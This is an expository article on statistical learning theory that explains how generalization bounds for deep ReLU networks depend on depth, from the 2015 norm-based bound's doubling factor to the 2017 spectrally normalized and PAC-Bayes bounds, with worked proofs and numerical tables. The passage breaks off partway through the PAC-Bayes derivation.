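# How generalization bounds for deep networks depend on depth: from exponential to linear in the number of layers

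## What is a generalization bound, and how can depth enter it?

In statistical learning theory, a generalization bound is a proved upper limit on how much worse a trained model does on new data than on its training data. Many bounds for deep neural networks grow with the number of layers, some so fast that adding ten layers multiplies the bound by a thousand. In practice, however, deeper and wider networks often do better on new data. The survey *Recent advances in deep learning theory* (He and Tao, 2020) likens this conflict to a "cloud" over the conventional theory. To judge whether the growth reflects a property of deep networks or only the way the bounds are proved, we need to see where the number of layers enters the formulas.

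### Networks, losses and the gap

A layered network alternates two operations. It multiplies its input vector by a matrix of trainable numbers, the weights, and then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which sets negative entries to zero and leaves the rest alone. With weight matrices $A_1,\dots,A_L$ and $\phi$ for the ReLU, the network computes

$$f(x)=A_L\,\phi(A_{L-1}\,\phi(\cdots\phi(A_1x)\cdots)).$$

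The depth is $L$, the width $h$ is the largest number of rows or columns in any of the matrices, and $W$ is the total number of weights. A classifier outputs one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score.

Suppose each example is an input with its correct label, drawn independently from one unknown distribution. The training loss $\hat R(f)$ is the average loss on the $n$ training examples, and the expected loss $R(f)$ is the average over the whole distribution. A held-out test set can only estimate $R(f)$. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, both losses are error rates. The generalization gap is $R(f)-\hat R(f)$.

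For a single network chosen before anyone looks at the data, the gap is easy to control, because the training loss is then an average of independent draws. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on such averages, keeps the gap below $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 50,000 examples and $\delta=0.01$ that is under 0.7 percentage points. But training picks a network because it does well on these very examples, so its training loss flatters it. The way out, which Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, sets out for finite classes, is to bound the worst gap over the whole class $F$ of networks that training could have returned. Adding up the failure probabilities of all $|F|$ members gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

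$$R(f)\;\le\;\hat R(f)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(|F|/\delta)}{2n}}\qquad\text{for every } f\in F.$$

Nearly all the bounds for deep networks have the same form. After one random draw of the data, an inequality holds for every function in a class, and it includes a term that grows with the richness of the class and shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

If a computer stores each of a network's $W$ weights in 32 bits, there are at most $2^{32W}$ different networks, and $\ln|F|$ is about $22W$. With a million weights and 50,000 examples, the square-root term is about 15, so the theorem guarantees only that the error rate is at most the training error plus 15. Such a bound is vacuous, which *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) defines as lying above the largest value the loss can take. An error rate never exceeds 1, so a bound of 1 or more holds even for a classifier that is always wrong. A bound slightly below 1 can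 also be of little use. With ten equally common classes, blind guessing is wrong 90% of the time, so a bound of 0.95 doesn't show that the network does better than guessing.

### Why the scale of the output matters

A norm-based bound measures capacity by the size of the weights rather than their number, but it cannot simply add a measure of size to the training error rate. Multiplying every weight matrix in an $L$-layer ReLU network by the same positive number $c$ multiplies every score by $c^L$, because a positive factor passes straight through each ReLU. The ranking of the classes stays the same. For example, halving all the weights of a ten-layer network divides its outputs by 1,024 without changing any prediction. Shrinking the weights could therefore reduce the bound's capacity term to almost nothing while leaving the training error rate unchanged.

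Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* that cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, keeps falling as the outputs grow, even after the network gets every training example right. The weights therefore keep growing as long as training continues, so their raw norm depends partly on when training stopped.

The remedy is to measure weights against the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others. The margin loss $\hat R_\gamma(f)$ is the fraction of training examples whose margin is at most $\gamma$, so it counts correct but hesitant predictions as mistakes. Shrinking the weights now has a price, since it shrinks the margins too. A typical margin bound reads

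$$R(f)\;\le\;\hat R_\gamma(f)+\text{constant}\times\frac{\text{size of the weights}}{\gamma\sqrt n}.$$

The $\gamma$ in the denominator comes from a smoothing step. The proof in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) uses a ramp loss that equals 1 for wrong predictions and falls linearly to 0 at margin $\gamma$. Its slope has magnitude $1/\gamma$, so changing the margin by $t$ changes the loss by at most $t/\gamma$.

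### Measuring how rich a class is

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit noise. Give each training input $x_i$ a random sign $\epsilon_i$, plus or minus one with equal probability, find the function whose outputs agree best with the signs, and average over all the ways the signs can fall:

$$\mathrm{Rad}(F)=\mathbb E_\epsilon\,\sup_{f\in F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\epsilon_i f(x_i).$$

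A class with one member has Rademacher complexity 0, and a class that can produce every pattern of plus and minus ones on the sample has Rademacher complexity 1. The proof replaces the unknown expected loss with the average loss on a second, imaginary sample. It then introduces noise by using coin flips to swap examples between the two samples, which leaves their joint distribution unchanged. It follows that the gap of every function is at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the class of losses, plus a term of order $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/n}$. In *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) formalized the whole argument in the proof-checking language Lean.

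Covering numbers turn an infinite class into a finite one. $N(F,u)$ is the smallest number of functions such that every member of $F$ lies within distance $u$ of one of them, where distance means the root-mean-square difference on the sample. Its logarithm then plays the part of $\ln|F|$. Dudley's entropy integral combines covers at all scales, coarse and fine, into a bound on Rademacher complexity:

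$$\mathrm{Rad}(F)\le 4\alpha+\frac{12}{\sqrt n}\int_\alpha^{c/2}\sqrt{\ln N(F,u)}\;du,$$

where $c$ is a ceiling on the size of the functions on the sample and $\alpha$, the finest scale in use, can be any positive number below $c/2$. If one covers the class by laying a grid over the weights, the grid needs on the order of $(1/u)^W$ points, and the logarithm brings the parameter count back. Bartlett and colleagues cover whole weight matrices of limited norm instead, and the size of the network then appears only inside a logarithm and in how many norms the formula contains.

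PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") apply to a randomly perturbed network. One fixes a distribution $P$ over weights before seeing the data, trains the network to weights $w$, and adds random noise $v$ to them. In the form that Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, use, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

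$$\mathbb E_v\,R(f_{w+v})\le \mathbb E_v\,\hat R(f_{w+v})+2\sqrt{\frac{2\left(\mathrm{KL}(w+v\,\|\,P)+\ln(2n/\delta)\right)}{n-1}}.$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the distribution of $w+v$ equals $P$ and grows as the two move apart. It replaces the $\ln|F|$ of the finite case. When the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in each weight, and $P$ is the same Gaussian centred at zero, the divergence is $\|w\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$, so a network that tolerates a lot of noise has a small bound. Depth enters the bound because the amount of noise a network tolerates depends on how much a disturbance in one layer grows as it passes through the others.

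### Three matrix norms and the linear case

Norm-based bounds differ in which norm they use, and the choice has large effects. Take the matrix

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it stretches a vector, is 4, since it sends $(0,1)$ to $(0,4)$. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries, is $\sqrt{9+16}=5$. Its (2,1) norm, the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the columns, is $3+4=7$. (Bartlett and colleagues apply this norm to the transposed weight matrix, so they add up the lengths of the rows, which gives the same answer here.) The spectral norm is always at most the Frobenius norm, which is at most the (2,1) norm, and the gaps between them can grow large as a network gets wider. For the identity matrix of size $h$, the three norms are 1, $\sqrt h$ and $h$.

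A layer's weight matrix multiplies the distance between two vectors by at most its spectral norm, and a ReLU never increases that distance. The network's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in output to change in input, is therefore at most the product of the layers' spectral norms.

For a single layer with a single output, theory and practice are on good terms. Consider the linear predictors $x\mapsto w\cdot x$ with weight norm $\|w\|\le M$, on inputs with $\|x\|\le B$. For given signs, the best $w$ points along the vector $\sum_i\epsilon_i x_i$, so

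$$\mathrm{Rad}(F)=\frac Mn\,\mathbb E\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^n\epsilon_i x_i\Big\|\;\le\;\frac Mn\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n\|x_i\|^2}\;\le\;\frac{MB}{\sqrt n}.$$

The middle step squares the length and expands it. Every cross term contains a product $\epsilon_i\epsilon_j$ of independent signs, which averages to zero, so only the squared lengths of the inputs remain. The sum of $n$ vectors with random signs therefore has length about $B\sqrt n$, as in a random walk, rather than $Bn$.

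This bound does not depend on the number of weights. With $M=10$, $B=1$, margin $\gamma=1$ and 50,000 examples, the complexity term $2MB/(\gamma\sqrt n)$ is about 0.09, whether the predictor has ten weights or ten million. There is also little room to improve the middle expression above, because Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *On the Rademacher Complexity of Linear Hypothesis Sets*, proved a lower bound within a constant factor of it, which is $\sqrt2$ for the Euclidean norm. Later work on deep networks tries to match this bound for linear predictors. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, start from it and ask whether suitable limits on the norms could make a network's bound equally independent of depth and width.

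### Three ways for depth to enter

If all the matrices are $h$ by $h$, the parameter count is $W=Lh^2$, which grows linearly with depth at fixed width. The classical parameter-counting bounds use the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. For ReLU networks the VC dimension is of order $LW$, up to logarithms, which gives a bound of order $Lh/\sqrt n$. This bound is also linear in depth at fixed width, but it is far too large. At width 100 and with 50,000 examples, it is about 4.5 for ten layers and about 9 for twenty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) explains that bounds of this kind only start to be useful once there are at least about as many examples as parameters.

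A sharper proof cannot make a bound useful if the bound depends only on the architecture and on $n$. Experiments by Zhang and co-workers showed in 2017 that deep networks can fit randomly assigned labels almost perfectly. With ten classes and random labels, such a network has a training error near 0 and an expected error of 0.9. The bound takes the same value for random labels as for real ones, so it has to be at least 0.9 in both cases. A useful bound must therefore also depend on the trained weights, the data or the training algorithm, which is the main argument for using norms.

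Norms bring in depth by another route, the norm product. Take a bound of the form

$$\frac{B}{\gamma\sqrt n}\prod_{i=1}^L\|A_i\|,$$

in which $L$ serves only to mark where the product stops. With $B=\gamma=1$, 50,000 examples, and every layer having the same norm, its values are:

| Layers | Norm 1 per layer | Norm 1.1 per layer | Norm 2 per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0045 | 0.0072 | 0.14 |
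| 10 | 0.0045 | 0.012 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 0.0045 | 0.030 | 4,700 |
| 50 | 0.0045 | 0.52 | 5 trillion |

A bound can depend on depth implicitly, through a product of the layers' weight norms. Bartlett and colleagues correctly write that the number of layers makes "no explicit appearance" in their bound outside logarithms and the indices of sums and products, but the product can still grow with depth. The bound of Golowich and colleagues is independent of depth only if the norm product stays bounded. They call that assumption "quite restrictive in practice" and note that Frobenius norms of 2 are enough to make the bound grow exponentially with depth. According to *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025), attempts to control a network's Lipschitz constants near its starting weights have usually put a term exponential in the depth $L$ into the bound.

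Keeping every norm below 1 helps only up to a point, because the margin shrinks as well. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro observe that if $B$ times the product of spectral norms falls below $\gamma/2$, no training example can reach margin $\gamma$, and the margin loss is 1. The ratio of norm product to margin therefore has a lower limit but no upper limit, and its size depends heavily on which norm the formula uses. Ten identity matrices of width 100 have a spectral norm product of 1 and a Frobenius norm product of ten billion, although stacking them leaves a vector with no negative entries unchanged.

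An explicit depth factor is a term that contains $L$ itself, such as $\sqrt L$, $L^{3/2}$ or the $2^L$ in a 2015 bound by Neyshabur and co-workers. It multiplies the contribution of the norms, so it remains even when every layer has norm 1. Training the network differently can lower the norms but not this factor, which comes from the proof. A different proof may avoid it.

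## Why did the 2015 bound double with every added layer?

Norm-based bounds for neural networks go back to the 1990s. Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, argued that the size of a network's weights can matter more for generalization than their number. The argument also appeared in a shorter conference paper. There Bartlett, in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, took networks of sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs, and let the absolute weights entering any one unit add up to at most $a$. Up to logarithmic factors, the error rate on new data then exceeds a margin-based training error by at most about

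$$(ca)^{L(L+1)/2}\sqrt{\frac{\ln d}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of input coordinates and $c$ is a constant. The number of units does not appear, so the layers can be as wide as one likes. Depth is another matter. The exponent is 15 for five layers and 55 for ten, and if $ca=2$ the ten-layer factor is about 36 quadrillion.

The proof tracks the largest number of points that the networks can label in every possible way while keeping their outputs at least $\gamma$ away from a threshold. Each added layer multiplies this number by about $(a/\gamma)^2$ and requires examining the layers below at a scale $32a$ times finer. The exponent grows so fast because these refinements accumulate, so that successive layers contribute factors of $a$, $a^2$, $a^3$ and so on to the bound. Koltchinskii and Panchenko, in *Empirical Margin Distributions and Bounding the Generalization Error of Combined Classifiers*,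 reduced the exponent from $L(L+1)/2$ to $L$, and the margin factor from $1/\gamma^L$ to $1/\gamma$.

The doubling is older than 2015. By then the bound was roughly a product with one norm per layer, and a version that Rakhlin (2019), in *Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, credits to Bartlett and Mendelson in 2003 has an explicit $2^L$ in front of that product. Older results already covered sums of absolute weights. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, added a theorem for a whole family of norms, including the Frobenius norm, and lower bounds to compare it with.

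### The theorem

Take ReLU networks with $L$ layers and a single output, on inputs of length at most $B$, and let the product of the layers' Frobenius norms be at most $M$. For this class $F_L$, the theorem gives

$$\mathrm{Rad}(F_L)\;\le\;2^{L-1}\,\frac{MB}{\sqrt n}.$$

The fraction on the right is the guarantee for a linear predictor with weight norm $M$. Width is absent, and everything that depth adds explicitly sits in $2^{L-1}$. (Golowich and colleagues write the factor as $2^L$, which differs only by a constant.)

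In its general form the theorem measures a layer by taking the $p$-norm of the weights entering each unit and then the $q$-norm of the resulting list. Each added layer then costs a factor of

$$2\,h^{\max(0,\;1-1/p-1/q)}.$$

The width $h$ drops out whenever $1/p+1/q\ge1$. The Frobenius norm, with $p=q=2$, meets this condition with equality. Limiting the Euclidean norm of each unit's weights separately corresponds to $p=2$ and $q=\infty$, and the factor per layer becomes $2\sqrt h$, or 20 at width 100.

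That width factor is necessary. Suppose we replace a unit with $h$ identical copies and the next layer averages them. The network computes the same function, and no unit in the copied layer has larger weights than before, but the averaging weights of $1/h$ have a Euclidean norm of $1/\sqrt h$. Doing this in many layers, or with many copies, pushes the norm product towards zero without changing the network's outputs. Limiting that product therefore doesn't restrict which functions the network can compute unless the width is limited too.

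The complexity enters the margin bound on the error rate as $2\,\mathrm{Rad}(F)/\gamma$, as in Neyshabur's *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017). The limit on the norms must be fixed before seeing the data, but the norms of a trained network are known only afterwards. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Generalization bounds for neural networks* shows the usual fix, which is to sort the possible norms into ranges whose upper end is twice the lower end, apply the bound to every combination of ranges, and divide the permitted failure probability among those combinations. This adds only a small term to the bound.

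### Peeling off a layer

The proof removes one layer at a time, a technique called peeling. Let the $i$-th matrix have Frobenius norm at most $M_i$, and let $g(x)$ be the vector that enters the last ReLU, so that $f(x)=A_L\,\phi(g(x))$. Neyshabur and colleagues define Rademacher complexity with an absolute value around the sum, which affects the bound.

The top matrix goes first. With a single output, $A_L$ is a row of weights, and for given signs the best row of length $M_L$ points along the vector it multiplies, exactly as for a linear predictor. Hence

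$$n\,\mathrm{Rad}(F_L)=M_L\;\mathbb E_\epsilon\sup_g\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^n\epsilon_i\,\phi(g(x_i))\Big\|.$$

The vector inside the norm has one coordinate for each unit of the layer below. Doubling the weights that enter a unit doubles its coordinate, because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor. The layer has a fixed total of squared weights, $M_{L-1}^2$, to divide among its units, and the squared length of the vector is the sum of the squared coordinates. That sum is largest when the whole total goes to the unit with the highest ratio of squared coordinate to squared weights. All the other units can be set to zero, so the width drops out of the bound. This leaves a network $f'$ with $L-1$ layers and one output, followed by a ReLU.

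The contraction inequality then removes the ReLU, at a cost of 2:

$$\mathbb E_\epsilon\sup_{f'}\Big|\sum_{i=1}^n\epsilon_i\,\phi(f'(x_i))\Big|\;\le\;2\;\mathbb E_\epsilon\sup_{f'}\Big|\sum_{i=1}^n\epsilon_i\,f'(x_i)\Big|.$$

The right-hand side is $2n$ times the complexity of networks with one layer fewer, so altogether

$$\mathrm{Rad}(F_L)\le 2M_L\,\mathrm{Rad}(F_{L-1}).$$

A network with $L$ matrices has $L-1$ ReLU layers between them, so the argument takes $L-1$ rounds. Together, these rounds contribute the factors $2^{L-1}$ and $M_2M_3\cdots M_L$. Only the first matrix is then left, which gives a linear predictor with complexity at most $M_1B/\sqrt n$.

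### Where the 2 comes from

Because a ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, the contraction inequality can remove it without a factor of 2 when bounding the largest sum $\sum_i\epsilon_i\phi(f'(x_i))$. The 2 appears when bounding the largest absolute value of that sum. The peeling proof needs the absolute value because the layer above can give a unit a negative weight, which makes a very negative sum as useful for fitting noise as a very positive one.

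For given signs, the largest absolute value is either the largest sum or the largest sum after reversing every sign. Neither is negative, because the class contains the zero function, so the larger is at most the two added together. Reversing every sign doesn't change the signs' distribution, so the two have the same average. The average with absolute values is therefore at most twice the average without them. Rakhlin places the doubling at this step. The University of Illinois' *Deep learning theory lecture notes* derive it by taking the union of a class of functions and its negation, which at most doubles the complexity.

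Before the ReLU is applied, the absolute value changes nothing because the class of networks is symmetric. If a network computes $f'$, flipping the signs in its top matrix gives $-f'$. The ReLU breaks this symmetry because its outputs are never negative.

This also explains the exception that Neyshabur and colleagues found. An anti-symmetric activation satisfies $\sigma(-z)=-\sigma(z)$, as the hyperbolic tangent does, and the class stays symmetric after it. If the activation has Lipschitz constant at most 1 and the absolute weights entering each unit add up to at most $a$, they obtain

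$$\mathrm{Rad}(F_L)\;\le\;2\,a^L\,b\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2d)}{n}},$$

where $b$ is the largest absolute value of any input coordinate. The 2 now appears once, whatever the depth. Unfortunately the exception does not cover the ReLU.

Golowich and colleagues call the 2 in the contraction inequality "generally unavoidable", meaning that no smaller constant works for all classes of functions, but a particular class may not need it. Suppose there is one training input and the networks can produce any output between $-1$ and 1 on it. The complexity, defined with the absolute value, is 1. After a ReLU the outputs range from 0 to 1 and the complexity is still 1, but the inequality allows for 2. The peeling proof assumes the worst case afresh at every layer, although a single network may be unable to realize all those worst cases together. The University of Illinois notes make the same criticism, that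 the proof does not "coordinate" the behaviour of adjacent layers.

### What the doubling costs

If every layer has Frobenius norm 1, the norm product is 1 at any depth. With $B=\gamma=1$ as well, the complexity term in the error bound is $2\cdot2^{L-1}/\sqrt n$.

| Layers | Factor $2^{L-1}$ | Complexity term with 50,000 examples | Examples needed to bring the term down to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
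| 1 | 1 | 0.009 | 400 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.018 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 16 | 0.14 | 102,400 |
| 10 | 512 | 4.6 | 105 million |
| 20 | 524,288 | 4,700 | 110 trillion |

The term shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so offsetting each doubling takes four times as many examples. A ten-layer network needs $512^2$, or about 262,000, times as many examples as a linear predictor for the same guarantee. With 50,000 examples, the bound is vacuous for networks with eight or more layers.

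The spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm, so a network whose layers all have Frobenius norm 1 cannot produce an output longer than its input. If inputs have length at most 1, this alone limits the network's Rademacher complexity to 1, without peeling. For ten layers and 50,000 examples, the theorem gives a weaker bound of 2.3. More generally, $MB$ bounds the outputs and therefore the complexity, and the theorem improves on that bound only if $n$ is larger than $4^{L-1}$, which for 50,000 examples means at most eight layers.

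An even simpler case shows that the factor can be far too large. Rakhlin considers very thin networks, in which every matrix after the first is a single non-negative number. Those numbers pass straight through the ReLUs and multiply together, so that a network of any depth computes

$$f(x)=w_L\,w_{L-1}\cdots w_2\;\phi(w_1\cdot x).$$

This thin network is a linear predictor with one ReLU and a rescaling. Its complexity depends on the product of the norms but not on the number of layers, yet the theorem's bound still doubles with each added layer. Golowich and colleagues argue that a satisfactory analysis should give a depth-independent bound for this class. Thin networks are a trivial case, though, and they don't show how complexity depends on depth when the layers are full matrices.

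### What the lower bounds rule out

Neyshabur and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of examples that any proof could require. They built networks with small norms that can fit every possible labelling of a set of points. If a class contains such networks, a perfect fit to that many examples is no evidence that the network will generalize, because the class would have fitted random labels equally well.

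The points are all $n=2^D$ vectors of length $D$ with entries $\pm1$. The first layer has one unit per point, with weights equal to the point's entries and a threshold chosen so that the unit responds only to that point. The second layer has a single unit, which adds these responses with weight $+1$ or $-1$ according to each point's desired label. A chain of single units with weight 1 then extends the network to depth $L$ without changing the norm product. (A ReLU in the chain would turn an output of $-1$ into 0, but the network can use outputs 0 and 2 instead, with a decision threshold of 1.) The first two matrices each have a Frobenius norm of about $\sqrt n$, so the norm product is about $n$, up to logarithmic factors.

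Networks with norm product $M$ can fit arbitrary labels on roughly $M$ points, so no guarantee for the whole class can hold with fewer than about $M$ examples. For the other norms in the family, the number of examples needed is at least about $M^{1/r}$, with $r=1/p+1/q$. Since $r$ is never more than 2, this is at least about $\sqrt M$. For every norm whose upper bound does not depend on the width, the lower bound is polynomial in the norm product and does not contain $L$.

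The picture changes if one limits only the overall norm of the weights. This is the quantity that weight decay, the common practice of penalizing the sum of squared weights during training, keeps small. Let $\mu^2$ be the sum of all the squared weights in the network. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, the norm product is at most

$$\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt L}\right)^L,$$

and a ReLU network can reach this value by shifting scale between layers until all of them have the same norm. The quantity in brackets is the typical norm of a layer. If it is 2, the class includes networks with norm product $2^L$, and by the construction above it takes about that many examples to learn: roughly a thousand for ten layers and a million for twenty. Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that under a limit on the overall norm an exponential dependence on depth is unavoidable. Strictly, for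 Frobenius norms this requires the typical layer norm to stay above 1. If it is below 1, the expression shrinks with depth and the lower bound says nothing.

The unavoidable growth in this result comes entirely from the norm product, which can grow exponentially with depth when only the overall norm is limited, so the result doesn't justify the factor $2^{L-1}$. When the norm product is fixed at $M$, about $4^{L-1}M^2B^2$ examples are enough by the upper bound, and about $M$ are necessary by the lower bound. These differ partly in the power of $M$, but only the upper bound depends explicitly on depth. The 2015 results therefore don't show that a ReLU network with a fixed norm product becomes harder to learn as it gets deeper.

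Neyshabur and colleagues asked whether a bound for ReLU networks could avoid the exponential factor, but they could show only that their own induction would not remove it. The induction would work only if adding a layer left the complexity of the class unchanged, and they give a small counterexample. The class contains two functions, with values $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$ on three sample points, and all weighted averages of the two. A further layer can subtract half of the second function from half of the first, which gives $(0.5,-0.5,0)$, and the ReLU turns this into $(0.5,0,0)$, which the original class could not produce. The complexity rises by a factor of 13/12.

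The complexity increases by only 8% in this example, which does not show that the increase recurs at every layer. Even if it did, nine added layers would roughly double the complexity, whereas the theorem's bound would grow by a factor of 512. The counterexample rules out one method of proof, but it does not show that the doubling is necessary. Golowich and colleagues later avoided the doubling by applying contraction to a different quantity.

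## How did the 2017 bounds trade the doubling for a product of layer norms?

Two papers from the summer of 2017 avoid the doubling at each ReLU by tracking how an error in one layer spreads through the layers above it. A ReLU can't enlarge such an error, and a weight matrix can multiply it by at most the matrix's spectral norm. The resulting bounds replace $2^{L-1}$ with $L^{3/2}$ and the product of Frobenius norms with a product of spectral norms.

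### The spectrally normalized margin bound

Bartlett and colleagues proved the first of these bounds. Let $s_i$ be the spectral norm of the weight matrix $A_i$. Before seeing the data, choose for each layer a reference matrix $M_i$ of the same shape, which may simply be zero, and let $b_i$ be the sum of the lengths of the rows of $A_i-M_i$. For ReLU networks on inputs of length at most $B$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every network and every margin $\gamma$ satisfy

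$$R(f)\le\hat R_\gamma(f)+\tilde O\left(\frac{B\ln h}{\gamma\sqrt n}\;\prod_{i=1}^L s_i\;\Big(\sum_{i=1}^L\Big(\frac{b_i}{s_i}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

$\tilde O$ leaves out constants and some logarithms. Bartlett and colleagues call the product of spectral norms times the bracket the spectral complexity of the network. The bracket corrects for how many directions the weights use and how far they lie from the reference. The number of classes does not appear in the bound, whereas earlier proofs that handled the class scores one by one included its square root as a factor.

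The constants are large. For norm limits fixed in advance, the explicit version multiplies the complexity term by $72\ln(2h)\ln n$. For a single layer of width 100 with $s_1=b_1=1$, $B=\gamma=1$ and 50,000 examples, the resulting term is about 18, and bringing it below 1 would take about 45 million examples. The theorem is therefore more useful for comparing how bounds scale than for certifying an error rate.

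### Covering a single layer

The proof counts how many networks are enough to approximate every network in the class on the training inputs. It starts with one layer and the case $M=0$. The layer's $n$ input vectors are the columns of a matrix $X$, so the layer computes $AX$.

One can split $A$ into matrices with a single nonzero entry each. This makes $AX$ a weighted average of simple pieces, of which there are at most $2h^2$, one for each position in the matrix and each sign. A result called Maurey's sparsification lemma replaces this long average with a short one. Draw $k$ pieces at random, with probabilities equal to their weights in the average, and take their plain mean. The expected squared error is at most $b^2\|X\|_F^2/k$, where $\|X\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, so at least one set of $k$ draws must do that well. There are no more than $(2h^2)^k$ such sets. Choosing $k$ just large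 enough for an error of $u$ gives, up to rounding,

$$\ln N\;\le\;\frac{b^2\,\|X\|_F^2}{u^2}\,\ln(2h^2).$$

The number of weights, $h^2$, appears only inside the logarithm.

### Following the error upwards

For each approximate output of the lower layers, the proof builds a new cover for the next layer. If the layers below have already produced an error $e_{i-1}$, layer $i$ stretches it by at most $s_i$ and adds an error $u_i$ of its own:

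$$e_i\le s_i\,e_{i-1}+u_i.$$

The error $u_i$ grows to at most $u_i\prod_{j>i}s_j$ by the time it reaches the output. The cover sizes multiply from layer to layer, so their logarithms add, whereas peeling multiplies the complexity itself.

Suppose we allow a total error of $u$ at the output and give layer $i$ a share $\alpha_i$ of it, with the shares adding up to 1. The layer's own error must then satisfy $u_i\prod_{j>i}s_j=\alpha_iu$. Its input has Frobenius norm at most $\|X\|_F\prod_{j<i}s_j$, where $X$ now holds the network's inputs. Substituting both into the formula for a single layer, the logarithm of its cover is at most

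$$\frac{\|X\|_F^2}{u^2}\Big(\prod_{j=1}^L s_j^2\Big)\frac{(b_i/s_i)^2}{\alpha_i^2}\,\ln(2h^2).$$

The layers below layer $i$ enlarge the input to be covered, and the layers above it enlarge the error, so the formula for layer $i$ includes every spectral norm except its own, $s_i$. Multiplying and dividing by $s_i^2$ extends the product to all layers and leaves the ratio $b_i/s_i$.

### Where the powers 2/3 and 3/2 come from

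It remains to choose the shares. Writing $r_i=b_i/s_i$, we want to make $\sum_i r_i^2/\alpha_i^2$ as small as possible. At the minimum, moving a little error from one layer to another must change nothing, which requires $r_i^2/\alpha_i^3$ to be the same for all layers. The shares are therefore proportional to $r_i^{2/3}$, and the sum becomes

$$\sum_{i=1}^L\frac{r_i^2}{\alpha_i^2}=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^L r_i^{2/3}\Big)^3.$$

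For two layers with ratios 1 and 8, the best shares are one fifth and four fifths, which give a sum of 125, compared with 260 for an equal split. Dudley's integral then uses the square root of the logarithm of the covering number, which turns the power 3 into 3/2. Since that square root is proportional to $1/u$, integrating it over all scales $u$ adds only another logarithm.

When all layers have the same ratio $r$, each gets $1/L$ of the permitted error. Dividing the error by $L$ multiplies the logarithm of the size of a layer's cover by $L^2$. There are $L$ layers, so the total grows as $L^3$ and its square root as $L^{3/2}$, which makes the correction factor $L^{3/2}r$.

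Like peeling, this argument treats the layers separately. It allows for every error pointing in the direction that the next matrix stretches most, which is one reason the bound is loose in practice, according to the University of Illinois notes.

### Reference matrices

Subtracting $M_i$ doesn't make the cover larger. Once we have an approximate input $\hat X$ to layer $i$, we know $M_i\hat X$ exactly, so we only need to cover $(A_i-M_i)\hat X$. Adding $M_i\hat X$ to every member of that cover gives a cover for $A_i\hat X$ with the same number of members.

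The reference can be any matrix that does not depend on the training data. Bartlett and colleagues suggest zero for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the identity matrix for residual networks, whose layers add their input to their output. The reference can also be the random initial weights, in which case $b_i$ measures how far training has moved layer $i$. A layer that training does not change then contributes nothing to the correction factor.

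This can weaken the dependence on depth. If every layer moves so little that $b_i/s_i=c/L$ for some constant $c$, the correction factor is $L^{3/2}\cdot c/L=c\sqrt L$. But the product in front contains the spectral norms of the full matrices $A_i$, so a network that starts with large spectral norms keeps a large product even if its weights never move.

### The PAC-Bayes version

A month after the first version of that paper, Neyshabur and colleagues published a shorter proof of a similar bound, by way of PAC-Bayes. Its main ingredient is a lemma about disturbing all the weights at once. Add a matrix $U_i$ to each layer, with spectral norm at most $s_i/L$. For any input of length at most $B$, the output then changes by at most

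$$e\,B\,\Big(\prod_{i=1}^L s_i\Big)\sum_{i=1}^L\frac{\|U_i\|}{s_i},$$

where $\|U_i\|$ is the spectral norm and $e\approx2.718$.

The proof goes up the network one layer at a time. Let $\Delta_i$ be the change in the output of layer $i$. The disturbed matrix $A_{i+1}+U_{i+1}$ stretches the existing change, and $U_{i+1}$ acts on the original signal, whose length is at most $B\prod_{j\le i}s_j$. So

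$$\Delta_{i+1}\le\Big(1+\frac1L\Big)s_{i+1}\,\Delta_i+\|U_{i+1}\|\,B\prod_{j\le i}s_j.$$

Apart from the spectral norms, each layer multiplies the change by at most $1+1/L$. Over all $L$ layers, the factor is at most $(1+1/L)^L$, which is 2.59 for ten layers, 2.69 for fifty, and always below $e$. If each layer could change by a fixed 10%, the factor for fifty layers would be $1.1^{50}$, or about 117. The bound avoids this exponential factor by allowing deeper networks only smaller disturbances per layer, and that restriction introduces a power of $L$ into the bound.

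To get from the lemma to a bound, Neyshabur and colleagues first rescale the layers so that they all have the same spectral norm $s$, which does not change what a ReLU network computes. They then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight. With probability at least one half, the noise matrices all have spectral norm at most $\sigma\sqrt{2h\ln(4Lh)}$. By the lemma, the output changes by no more than $\gamma/4$ if $\sigma$ is, up to a constant,

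$$\frac{\gamma}{L\,B\,s^{L-1}\sqrt{h\ln(Lh)}}.$$

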